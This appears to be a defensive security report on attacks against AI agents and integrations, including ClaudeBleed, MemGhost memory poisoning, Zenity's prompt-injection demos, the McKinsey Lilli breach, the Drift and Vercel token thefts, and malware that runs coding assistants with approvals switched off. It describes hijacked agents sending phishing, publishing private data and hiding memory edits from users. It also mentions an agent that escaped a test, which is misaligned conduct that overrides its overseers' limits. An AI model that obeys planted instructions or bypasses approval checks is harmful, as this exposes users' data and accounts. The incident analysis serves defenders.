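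LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed. Its demonstration extension needed no permissions of its own. According to aicentral's *Open Sesame!*, it could make Claude find a file labelled "Top Secret" in Google Drive, share it with an outside address and delete the evidence. On 6 May, Anthropic released a patch that asked the user for approval before sensitive actions. LayerX got around it within three hours by forcing Claude's extension into "Act without asking" mode.

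Anthropic also stopped outside scripts from giving Claude arbitrary instructions. The scripts could only start one of nine tasks built into the extension, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that another security company, Manifold Security, had found a way to start those tasks without the user. The extension waits for a click on a particular button. Browsers label each click as coming from a person or a script, but the extension did not check the label, so another extension could create the button and forge the click in six lines of code.

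In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. The rating rose to 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode, where the task ran at once. One built-in task finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, so a forged click could make changes as well as read data. But this attack is much weaker than ClaudeBleed because the attacker could only choose a task, not write one.

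Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold had also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could switch off all permission checks. Anthropic classed that report as informational because only the extension builds the address. The Hacker News agrees that nobody could exploit this remotely at the time, but warns that another bug might make it possible. Its staff unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found both weaknesses still there, so Manifold's claims have stronger independent support than most vendors' reports. Anthropic had issued no patch by 14 July.

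In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) groups this attack with three others from the same ten days in July and argues that they share one flaw. They do in a broad sense, since each abuses an agent's access, but developers can block forged clicks with one line of code and cannot block prompt injection that way.

Later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced new defences against hostile text. By default, the extension now approves actions it rates as safe, and a classifier blocks those that don't match the user's request. In Anthropic's own tests, attacks that reached the model succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 without these safeguards and never with them. The announcement does not mention forged clicks. A forged click looks like a request from the user, so a classifier that compares actions with the request might not block the resulting action. If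 the forged click still worked in that version, the new default would also have removed the approval box that had been an obstacle to the attack.

At the Black Hat security conference in August, researchers from the company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five browser agents by placing hostile instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Claude's extension sent phishing emails, that OpenAI's Atlas browser made a user's private GitHub repositories public, and that Google's Gemini in Chrome deleted machines rented from Amazon's cloud service.

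Atlas also placed a cheap order on Amazon and then got Rufus, Amazon's shopping agent, to swap the item for an Xbox. As in the ServiceNow test, a hijacked agent used a second agent, but these two belonged to different companies, so neither company's administrators could have prevented the attack by putting the agents on separate teams. To Amazon, the request presumably looked like a customer changing an order.

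Google fixed everything Zenity reported. For some of the flaws, the other makers said they couldn't reproduce them, already knew about them or didn't think them worth fixing. Perplexity did fix one that let an attacker use an invitation to take over the user's whole computer through its Comet browser.

### False memories and new agents

Most of these attacks end with the task, although their effects may last. An attacker who changes what an agent remembers can also influence later tasks, as Radware did with ChatGPT's Memory in ZombieAgent. The MemGhost tool writes emails intended to alter an agent's memory. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes the research, which appeared on 6 July.

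The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps notes about its user in plain text files and loads the important ones at the start of every session. In the attack, the victim's agent checks the inbox, reads the attacker's email, and uses its own file tools to save a false statement in its notes. Its reply doesn't mention the change. In a later session, the agent reads the note and relies on it. In one test, the false statement was that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had gone up to $10,000.

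The user has little chance of noticing. OpenClaw doesn't show its file edits in the chat, few people open the files themselves, and an agent that checks mail on a schedule may not send any message.

Blunt requests to save a note without mentioning it mostly failed, so the researchers trained a model to write better emails, rewarding it when a copy of the agent saved the note and didn't mention it. In 56 new test cases, the complete attack worked 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 in the background, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code kit and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack generally worked less often when the user could see the reply.

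These figures come from isolated test runs that began with the email already in the inbox. A real email would first have to pass spam filters and sender checks, so the rate in practice would probably be lower. But an attacker can send many emails, and one success is enough to affect every later session. Attackers can also plant memories through web pages. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent saves hidden text from a page and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

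Another July case involved creating an agent instead of altering one. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported on 24 July that a single phishing link could make OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents create a malicious one. In principle, such an agent could keep running long after the victim closed the page. Deleting the phishing message would not remove the agent, so a company would need an up-to-date list of its agents and who created each one.

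### McKinsey: system prompts in the user database

A changed system prompt affects everyone who uses a product, not just one user's agent as a false memory does. In February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall gained access to a database that held the system prompts of Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's own AI agent carried out the attack through an ordinary SQL injection, without hijacking Lilli's model.

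CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the company's agent found public documentation for more than 200 addresses where Lilli accepted requests from software. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of these stored users' searches in the database. Lilli's developers had protected the search text with parameterised queries, but the software pasted the field names sent with each search directly into the database command. The agent put its own database code in those field names. Over fifteen attempts, it used the error messages to work out the structure of the command, until the database returned live data.

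CodeWall says it had full access within two hours and could have read 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It could also write to the database. The same database held the system prompts, and CodeWall counted 95 sets of prompts and model settings.

Lilli's software, like the bicycle shop's, presumably adds the system prompt to the model's context in every conversation. An attacker who changed the stored prompt would therefore change the model's instructions in every conversation that used it, without having to send anyone a hostile document. The model would probably follow the new instructions, because its makers train it to follow the system prompt. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have altered financial advice or made Lilli put confidential information into answers that consultants might copy into client documents.

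CodeWall claims that such a change leaves no log trail. Tools that watch files and running programs may miss it, but many databases can record every write, and a company that keeps those records could see when someone changed a prompt. CodeWall describes what an attacker could have done with write access, but does not claim to have changed a prompt itself. It says it limited its testing to what it needed to confirm the flaws.

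McKinsey closed the open addresses on 2 March, the day after CodeWall's first email. It confirmed the vulnerability and said it had found no evidence that anyone accessed client data or clients' confidential information, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*. This doesn't necessarily contradict CodeWall's large numbers, which describe what its agent could have read rather than what anyone did read. The reliability of McKinsey's statement depends on how complete its logs were.

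Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, finds the vulnerability credible but the evidence for its claimed scope incomplete, which seems fair. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* repeats CodeWall's figures, which does not confirm them. The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, who considers the flaws classic failures of application security that happened to affect an AI system. He thinks the writable prompts received too little attention. A company could reduce the risk of tampering by storing its prompts where the software that handles user searches cannot change them.

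### How far each attack went

Brodt and colleagues divide attacks of this kind into seven stages. In the first, initial access, hostile text enters the model's context. In privilege escalation, the attacker overcomes the model's refusals, and in reconnaissance, the attacker has the model find out what it can reach. An attack has persistence if it lasts beyond one session, and command and control if the attacker can keep sending new orders. Lateral movement is the spread to other agents, users or programs. In the last stage, action on objective, the attack does its harm.

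Brodt and colleagues did not include any of the cases below in their own collection. The table applies four of their stages to them.

| Case | Initial access | Persistence | Lateral movement | Action on objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Support ticket | The ticket stays in the system | To a second agent | Confidential ticket copied; in other tests, administrator role assigned and records emailed |
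| GitHub MCP | Public issue | The issue stays on the project | None | Private information published |
| Claude for Chrome, forged click | Script from another extension | None | None | Built-in task started, with the user's approval in default mode |
| MemGhost | Email | False note loaded in every session | None | Later answers changed |
| McKinsey's Lilli | SQL injection | None; a changed prompt would have remained | None | Database read; no prompt changed |

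Brodt and colleagues' scheme distinguishes two kinds of persistence. Hostile text can wait in a mailbox or ticket until an agent retrieves it, or it can be stored in the agent's memory and enter every session. A company can deal with the first kind by deleting the ticket, but the second also requires cleaning the memory. The scheme's later stages give defenders more chances to stop an attack after an injection has succeeded. In the ServiceNow test, separate teams would have prevented the lateral movement, and a supervised tool could have prevented the copying.

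The scheme is less useful for explaining permissions. Brodt and colleagues write that AI systems have no user accounts in the conventional sense, and use "privilege" to mean what a model will do. But the ServiceNow attack worked because an agent with an administrator's access read a low-privileged user's ticket, and the scheme has no separate stage for that. It also leaves out conventional software exploits that don't begin with a prompt. This excludes the McKinsey break-in, even though changing a prompt there could have affected tens of thousands of people.

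The stage counts are also unreliable. The paper counts persistence as a stage of EchoLeak because the attack's email remained in the mailbox, which is true of almost any email. It doesn't count command and control as a stage of ZombieAgent, even though that attack's stored rule made ChatGPT fetch instructions from the attacker's emails. The paper's breakdown by period adds up to 22 attacks with four or more stages, which matches neither of the totals it gives elsewhere.

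Brodt and colleagues offer the scheme as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", and it works reasonably well as a checklist for defenders. However, the number of stages in an attack is a poor measure of the damage it does. The GitHub attack made private information public on the internet with a single agent, while the ServiceNow attack used two agents and showed one ticket to one user.

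## Breaches through stolen connector tokens

In August 2025, thieves copied customer data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent for websites. They ran their own queries with stolen OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce data, and did not hijack a model. In April 2026, the hosting company Vercel disclosed a theft that began with a token an employee had granted to an AI office product. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published a timeline precise to the second, so we can examine what a defender could have noticed at each step.

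### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

Drift is an agent that chats with visitors to a company's website. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Customers can connect Drift to other programs their staff use, and CyberScoop reported that it offered integrations with 58 outside tools.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the findings of Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025, the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. In its summaries, Salesloft does not explain how the attacker first got into the GitHub account. Zscaler lost data in the breach. Its security chief, Sam Curry, says in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta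 and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that the vendor had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Writing for Google, which owns Mandiant, they judge that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake. A customer database can contain such secrets because people paste them into support tickets.

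Austin Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* goes further, saying that attackers compromised the applications of more than 700 entities. But the figure is not a count of confirmed thefts. CyberScoop includes Okta itself among the 700 targets, and Okta lost no data. By the time of CyberScoop's report, nearly 40 victims had come forward publicly, more than 20 of them security vendors. A group on Telegram claimed responsibility without offering proof, according to Krebs on Security (2025), and Larsen saw no compelling evidence that tied the theft to any known group.

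Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, wrongly told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects Drift to users' mailboxes. The attacker had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and could reach only mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift. The software company Elastic had received no notification and its Salesforce data was safe, but it found that one of its mailboxes had been exposed. Google now advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen, but those who had relied on Salesloft's first notice would already have lost eight days.

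### The theft at Cloudflare, step by step

Cloudflare used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it, and it handled support cases in Salesforce. Cloudflare (2025) dates the first sign of the attacker to 9 August, when someone tested whether a Cloudflare customer's API token was valid. They used TruffleHog, an open-source program that searches text for secrets and can check whether they work. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from. It may have been in data stolen from another Drift customer, in which case the attacker was already trying stolen keys three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account.

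The table covers what happened inside that account. Cloudflare does not name the logs it used, so the third column is based on Salesforce's description of its own products. Salesforce keeps a login history by default, but detailed records of API calls (requests from other software), including queries and exports, require an add-on called Event Monitoring. The last column is a judgment about whether someone who knew only how Drift normally behaved could have written, before August 2025, a rule to detect the step.

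| Time (UTC) | Attacker's action | Log | Could a rule have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14:08 | Logged in with Drift's credential from 44.215.108.109, an AWS address | Identity log: login history | Yes, if it listed Drift's own addresses |
| 12 August, 22:14:09 | Listed all types of record in the account | Application log: API calls | Weakly; ordinary software may do this too |
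| 13 August, 19:33 | Logged in again, read the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them | Login history; API calls and queries | Yes for the login; for the query, only if Drift rarely read many cases |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users; queried case teams, the organisation's details and recent users | Application log: queries | Only where Drift had never used the table |
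| 14 August, 11:09:22 | Checked the limits on API use | Application log: API calls | Hardly; the request is harmless in itself |
| 14 to 16 August | Nothing | None | No |
| 16 August, 19:26 to 19:28 | Logged in and counted the support cases | Login history; queries | Yes for the login |
| 17 August, 11:11:23 | Logged in from 208.68.36.90, at the hosting company DigitalOcean | Identity log: login history | Yes |
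| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the text of the support cases in a bulk job | Application log: API calls and exports | Yes, if Drift did not normally export in bulk |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the job | Application log: API calls | Yes, but the data had gone |

The first login offered the best chance to detect the attack. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses, so a rule can flag any other address that successfully uses a Drift token, without any knowledge of the attacker. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* suggests a looser rule, which watches for logins from a network that an account has never used before. That rule might have missed the first login, because the attacker's first address belonged to Amazon, which also hosted Drift. It would more likely have caught a login from DigitalOcean, which was more likely to be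 new to the account.

An alert on that login would have come about 21 hours before the first broad query on support cases and four and a half days before the bulk export. Someone would have had to act on it within a day to prevent any data loss.

The steps in between are harder to judge. A count returns a single number, so a rule that looks for large downloads would miss it. A rule that flags queries to tables the account hasn't used before has a better chance, since Salesforce points out that integration accounts behave more predictably than people. But it would also raise an alert whenever Salesloft released a version of Drift that used another table. Datadog Security Labs' *Mapping out your unknown* describes a recurring order in attacks on Salesforce, in which the attacker signs in, lists what the account contains along with its size and limits, and then extracts data. Cloudflare's attacker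 followed this order closely. A rule could look for the whole sequence, which is more suspicious than any one step, but it would have to track events over several days. The published entries show a gap of 56 hours between 14 and 16 August (Cloudflare's text gives nearly 48), so a rule that added up warning signs over a single day would have reset before the attacker returned.

Cloudflare writes that the attacker spent hours on 14 August studying the company's Salesforce account. But the log entries Cloudflare published for that day fall into three bursts, the longest lasting 20 seconds, which looks more like a script than a person. One query, for the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, is almost identical to one that Google published from the wider campaign. Another query used a table with the suffix Salesforce gives to tables added by customers, so either a person chose that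 table or the script adapted to what it found.

The bulk export took three minutes and 22 seconds. Salesforce's built-in anomaly alerts could not have stopped it, because they don't block anything and some take hours to arrive. A customer would need a rule that blocks the export as it happens, which Salesforce calls a transaction security policy. Such a rule would be sensible if Drift never exported in bulk, but it could break the product if Drift sometimes copied whole tables to keep its data current. With even a late alert, Cloudflare could have begun replacing exposed keys several days earlier.

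The attacker deleted the job 24 seconds after the export ended, which removed the main evidence of the export. The separate logs survived, and Cloudflare used what was left to reconstruct a timeline that includes the deletion. Larsen and colleagues report that across the campaign, the attacker deleted query jobs but the logs remained.

Cloudflare began responding only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it, six days after the export and three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. By 25 August, Cloudflare had learned more and started its own full investigation. Cyber Daily reports that Tanium, another security company, also learned from a notification that it was a victim. Cloudflare does not say whether anyone was watching its Salesforce logs in August, so the delay doesn't show that detection was impossible. It later advised other companies to give their security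 teams the logs of traffic between outside services, but admitted that these can be hard to collect. Drift's tokens worked between Salesloft's systems and Salesforce's, so monitoring of Cloudflare's own network would not normally have captured the queries.

### What Google advised investigators to look for

Larsen and colleagues advised Drift customers to review every service connected to it, starting in Salesforce with the user account that the integration used. Investigators should look for unusual activity by that account and check how the Drift application had authenticated. This search is much narrower than a review of an employee's account, which mixes many kinds of work, because Drift's account should have shown only what the chat agent needed.

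Google also listed 20 network addresses, 18 of them exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It recommended searching for any Tor exit, because the attacker could have used others. It also published four client names, which programs send in a field called the user agent. One was the conspicuous "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", one resembled the name of Salesforce's own command-line tool, and two belonged to common Python software. An attacker can write anything in that field, so searching for these exact names helps find this campaign but little else. A rule that flagged any client name new to the Drift account could have been set up beforehand and might have caught the same activity.

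The third kind of evidence was the text of the queries, which Event Monitoring records in entries called UniqueQuery. Salesforce describes another investigation in which these entries showed that an intruder had queried the complete contact data. Only the more detailed real-time version shows which records a query returned, and it stores events for up to six months if someone has switched it on. Google also told victims to ask Salesforce support for the specific queries the attacker had used, which matters most for companies without the add-on because they have no detailed record of queries.

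Investigators then had to search their own records for secrets, because the attacker had searched them too. Google suggested looking for the characters that begin an AWS key, mentions of Snowflake, words such as "password", and the addresses of company login pages. It also recommended running TruffleHog, the program the attacker had used. Cloudflare built its own scanners and found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen cases. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

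### The same token at Okta and Zscaler

Okta, which sells identity software, had restricted its Salesforce account to approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attacker tried to use a stolen Drift token from an unapproved address and failed. Okta found the attempts in its logs after hearing about the breach. Setting up the restriction took considerable effort, including sending all employees' traffic through fixed addresses. Okta says many services don't offer such a setting.

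The company's experience is good evidence that the control works, because the same campaign succeeded at companies without it. The control would not have stopped queries sent from inside Drift's own environment, since those would have come from approved addresses. The attacker had been inside that environment but sent the queries from elsewhere, so the company was protected partly by luck.

Okta also recommends DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which binds a token to a secret key held by the program that requested it. The program must prove with each request that it has the key, so a copied token is useless without it. Okta has a commercial interest in DPoP because its products support it, but its reasoning is sound as long as the thief can't also copy the key.

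Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security. It left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it, and the attacker used it in the meantime. Salesforce alerted Zscaler a week after the thefts ended. Zscaler then revoked the token immediately, but Curry admitted that this "didn't really matter" by then.

### Vercel: one employee's "Allow All"

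Vercel hosts other companies' websites and applications. Its customers store settings there called environment variables, which a program reads when it runs. These variables often include database passwords and keys to other services, so anyone who can read them may also be able to get into the customers' systems.

The breach began at Context.ai, which makes AI agents for office work. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company released AI Office Suite in June 2025. The product's agents produced presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

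In March 2026, Context.ai stopped an intruder in its AWS environment, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, after receiving information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then reached internal systems, where they listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. Neither company explains how a token for an employee's Google data gave the attacker control of the whole account. This is a serious gap, because defenders would want to know whether narrower permissions would have prevented the takeover.

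In Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, explains that the company encrypts all stored environment variables. Encryption protects them if someone steals a disk, but not if an intruder gets into a system that can decrypt them. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read its value back, but the attacker obtained variables that weren't marked. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults, which suggests it no longer expects customers to identify every secret themselves.

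Vercel first said the breach affected a limited subset of customers, and it never published a number. It then searched its logs more widely, including records of who had read environment variables, and found a few more accounts that the attacker had compromised. It also found some customers with signs of a separate compromise that did not appear to have started at Vercel. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and others checked the software packages Vercel publishes and found no tampering. Vercel has since closed the incident.

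Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed the attack and demanded $2 million, according to ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far*. Larsen thought this person was probably an imposter, so the demand is poor evidence of what the attacker took.

Outside accounts differ on how the breach began. Trend Micro first dated it to around June 2024, a year before Context.ai released the product involved. In a later version of its analysis, Trend Micro says the intrusion started in about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer malware infected a machine at Context.ai. NHIMG attributes that finding to the security company Hudson Rock. The finding is plausible because such malware collects passwords, but neither Context.ai's nor Vercel's bulletin confirms it. iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* (2026) describes Context.ai's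 platform as integrated with Vercel's environment, whereas Context.ai describes an employee who signed up for a consumer product. Context.ai's version is more specific, and nothing in Vercel's bulletin contradicts it.

### What the companies had granted and what revocation fixed

Companies that connected Drift to Salesforce had chosen the product, and an administrator had set up the connection. At Vercel, one employee could give an outside application access to the company by clicking through a sign-up page. Context.ai says that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this, but it has an interest in sharing the blame, and Vercel's bulletin does not discuss the settings. A rule that employees may connect only approved applications to their work accounts would probably have stopped the Vercel breach at its first step. It would not have stopped the Drift breach, because the companies had approved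 Drift themselves.

Different companies could see different parts of each attack. A Drift customer with Event Monitoring could see a few odd logins and queries in its own account. Salesforce could see the same few addresses using Drift tokens at one customer after another, and it warned Zscaler about unauthorised addresses. In the Vercel case, Context.ai noticed an intruder on its servers but could not see what the tokens were doing at Google. Vercel's administrators could have looked up which outside applications had access to employees' accounts. Vercel now recommends that other companies do this, and it published the identifier of Context.ai's application so they can search for it. A match would show that somebody had granted the application access, but it would not show whether anybody had misused that access.

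Revocation worked quickly where one company controlled the tokens. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens at once, and Cloudflare saw no further activity from the attacker. This did not cover the Drift Email tokens, which Google revoked later. Customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves in each product.

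Context.ai closed its servers, but that alone did not cancel the tokens the intruder had already copied. Neither bulletin says when the employee's token stopped working. Cancelling it might not have helped much once the attacker had a way into Vercel's internal systems.

Revoking a token also can't recover stolen data, which in both breaches included other credentials. Cloudflare's 104 tokens would have kept working after Drift lost its access, as would the database passwords in Vercel's environment variables. Vercel therefore warned customers that deleting their projects or even their accounts was not enough, and that they should replace the secrets first. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the breach a double supply chain attack because access to Context.ai led to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers.

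### Whether these were AI incidents

Neither the Drift attack nor the Context.ai attack depended on how a model behaves, although both companies sold AI agents and reports of the breaches usually mention it. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth Hoarding Problem* argues that the Vercel breach was caused by the decades-old practice of storing long-lived tokens with broad access in one place, and that it involved no prompt injection, model fault or flaw in MCP. Arcade sells security for agents, so it gains from the attention, but the companies' bulletins support its description. Panther recounts a similar later incident involving Gainsight, a maker of customer management software, in which Salesforce again revoked an outside application's tokens.

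The Drift breach was an ordinary integration breach at a company that sold an AI product. If Salesloft had replaced Drift's model with a fixed menu of questions, the chat window would still have needed access to Salesforce, and the thieves could have stolen the same tokens.

The Vercel case is less clear. Context.ai's users gave its agents access to other applications so the agents could act in them. An agent that may have to do almost any office task is easier to set up with "Allow All" than with a short list of permissions, so employees have a reason to grant it more access than a calendar tool or a chat window would need. This does connect the breach to AI, but the connection rests on one employee's choice at one company, and people have also given broad permissions to software that contained no model.

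## Breaches through altered software and stolen model keys

Unlike the thieves in the Salesloft Drift breach, who copied tokens, some attackers have altered a coding assistant or an MCP server so that it worked for them on a computer whose owner had installed it willingly. Criminals also steal model keys, the credentials that let someone use a paid AI model at the key owner's expense, and altered software often searches for them. The cases below are real intrusions, not demonstrations, although one intruder turned out to be a researcher's AI agent that had escaped from a test.

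### Amazon Q and Nx: orders in the user's place

In July 2025, an attacker put an instruction to wipe users' machines into the official extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Amazon keeps the extension's code on GitHub, where anyone may propose a change but only Amazon should be able to accept one. AWS said in a security bulletin that its build system had a GitHub token with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used that token to add code to the project, and Amazon's automated release process shipped it to users.

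The added code would have started the command-line version of Q with its approval requests switched off, then given it plain-English instructions to delete files and cloud resources. Outside researchers reported the change to AWS, which replaced the extension. AWS said a syntax error had kept the code from running and that no customer environment had changed. The attacker claimed to have broken the code on purpose, as a warning. No damage has been confirmed, but the code failed for reasons unrelated to Amazon's checks.

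The attack on Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript projects, did far more harm. Developers install Nx from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and publishing a new version requires the project's token. In August 2025, an attacker obtained that token through one of the project's automated workflows on GitHub. The workflow pasted the title of each proposed change into a command and ran it. Anyone could propose a change, so the attacker proposed one with commands in its title.

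The attacker used the token to publish altered versions of Nx on 26 August. When a developer installed one, a script collected SSH keys (which give remote access to servers), GitHub and npm tokens, and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked whether the computer had Claude Code, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started the assistant with its permission checks off and asked it to list files likely to contain secrets. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

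Users reported the altered packages, and npm removed them after about five hours. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed credentials, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the uploads. Attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. It is unclear how much of this damage required an AI assistant, since the script collected tokens without one. The assistant mainly saved the attacker from writing code to search each place a developer might keep secrets.

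Training a model to distrust text from its tools would have done little against either attack, because a program on the user's own computer made the request in the user's place. Developers also have legitimate reasons to ask an assistant to find configuration files. Preventing other programs from turning off the assistant's approval requests would protect users better, though it would inconvenience companies that run coding agents unattended.

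### postmark-mcp: one extra recipient

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, the security firm Koi found that postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm for sending mail through Postmark, was secretly copying every message to its developer. The package came from an independent developer, not Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but in the sixteenth the developer added a single line that put their own address in the BCC field.

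The agent host's log would show an ordinary tool call, because the server added the recipient after the agent asked it to send the email. An investigator would have to check the mail service's record to see the extra address. Koi noticed the change because its software compares how a package behaves from one version to the next.

Emails sent by software often contain invoices, password resets and customers' personal details. Koi estimated from download numbers that about 300 organisations were using the package, which is not a count of victims. The developer removed the package from npm, but this did not affect copies already installed.

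A company can protect itself against such changes by approving one version of a package and refusing later ones until someone has checked them. Waiting a day before installing each update would have avoided the altered Nx packages, but not the altered version of postmark-mcp, which stayed available for about a week. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the rule needs exceptions.

### LiteLLM: one program with everybody's keys

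LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers call models from many providers through one interface. A company can run it as a gateway that takes requests from the company's other programs, adds the right provider's key to each, and passes them on. The company can then set budgets in one place and keep provider keys out of those other programs.

The gateway also puts all the keys in one place. An intruder who gets into it may find keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several cloud services, whereas an ordinary program may hold only one provider's key. If one provider revokes its key, the others still work. Every prompt passes through the gateway, so an intruder who keeps access can also read what the company sends to its models.

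In March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the theft of their publishing credentials to Trivy, a security scanner in their build process that the attackers had already compromised. The altered versions gathered environment variables, SSH keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers' server. One version ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM.

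An engineer discovered the malware because a fault in it made his computer run out of memory. LiteLLM had come with another package that he was using with his code editor. PyPI blocked the altered versions the same day. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, later confirmed that the compromise had affected it. The maintainers said that customers who ran the official packaged gateway had not received the malicious code, because that package specified exact versions of its components.

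In a separate case, an intruder exploited a vulnerability in a LiteLLM gateway, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which summarises research by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant.

These attackers all changed ordinary code and left the models alone, unlike the backdoors that researchers have trained into model weights in experiments.

### LLMjacking and the market for stolen keys

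In 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for the theft of access to paid AI models and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Help Net Security reports that two years later, Mandiant was working with victims whose charges exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached up to $1 million in total.

Google found that one group of criminals breaks into companies, and another pools the stolen access and sells it to subscribers. A service called Jet Night advertises unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can only make a profit with stolen keys. The low price is some evidence of that, but a dishonest seller could also save money by passing off a cheap model as an expensive one.

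One supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and ran up nearly $1 million in charges for the victim. That is just under $2 a call, which suggests very long prompts or answers. A company that counts requests without adding up their cost could badly underestimate such a theft.

In March 2026, attackers stole a model key from METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) gives METR's explanation. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server that was reachable from the internet but was supposed to require a Google login. The dashboard that controlled the agents was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written most of it. A flaw in the dashboard switched off the login check without warning, so strangers could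 use the dashboard for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of new websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then used the dashboard to ask one of the agents for its model key. The agent had no way to distinguish the attacker from an authorized user. The attacker also installed an SSH key to keep access to the server.

The attacker used the key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the provider had given METR free credits. METR did not notice right away because its own experiments use a lot of computing power and the key had no spending cap. An alert on unusual volume works poorly for a customer like this. An alert on calls from unfamiliar addresses might have worked better, if METR knew which servers its researchers were using.

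METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, which limited what an intruder could have taken from the server. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and changed its rules on keeping METR credentials on outside machines.

### Keys in other companies' hands

Many developers keep model keys on platforms that host their applications. In October 2026, attackers broke into a series of these platforms. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine that had disclosed incidents by 30 October. According to public reports, the attackers looked for environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models.

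OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, disclosed one of these breaches on 17 October. Its optional Console service stores a team's model keys so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. An intruder reached an old system the night before and may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of Console users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Keys stored only on users' own computers were not at risk.

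OpenCode emailed the affected users and told them to revoke their keys with each provider. A copied key works until the provider cancels it, even if the user deletes it from Console. A spending limit in Console would not have stopped the thief's requests, which go straight to the provider. Users could look for misuse only in their provider's usage and billing records.

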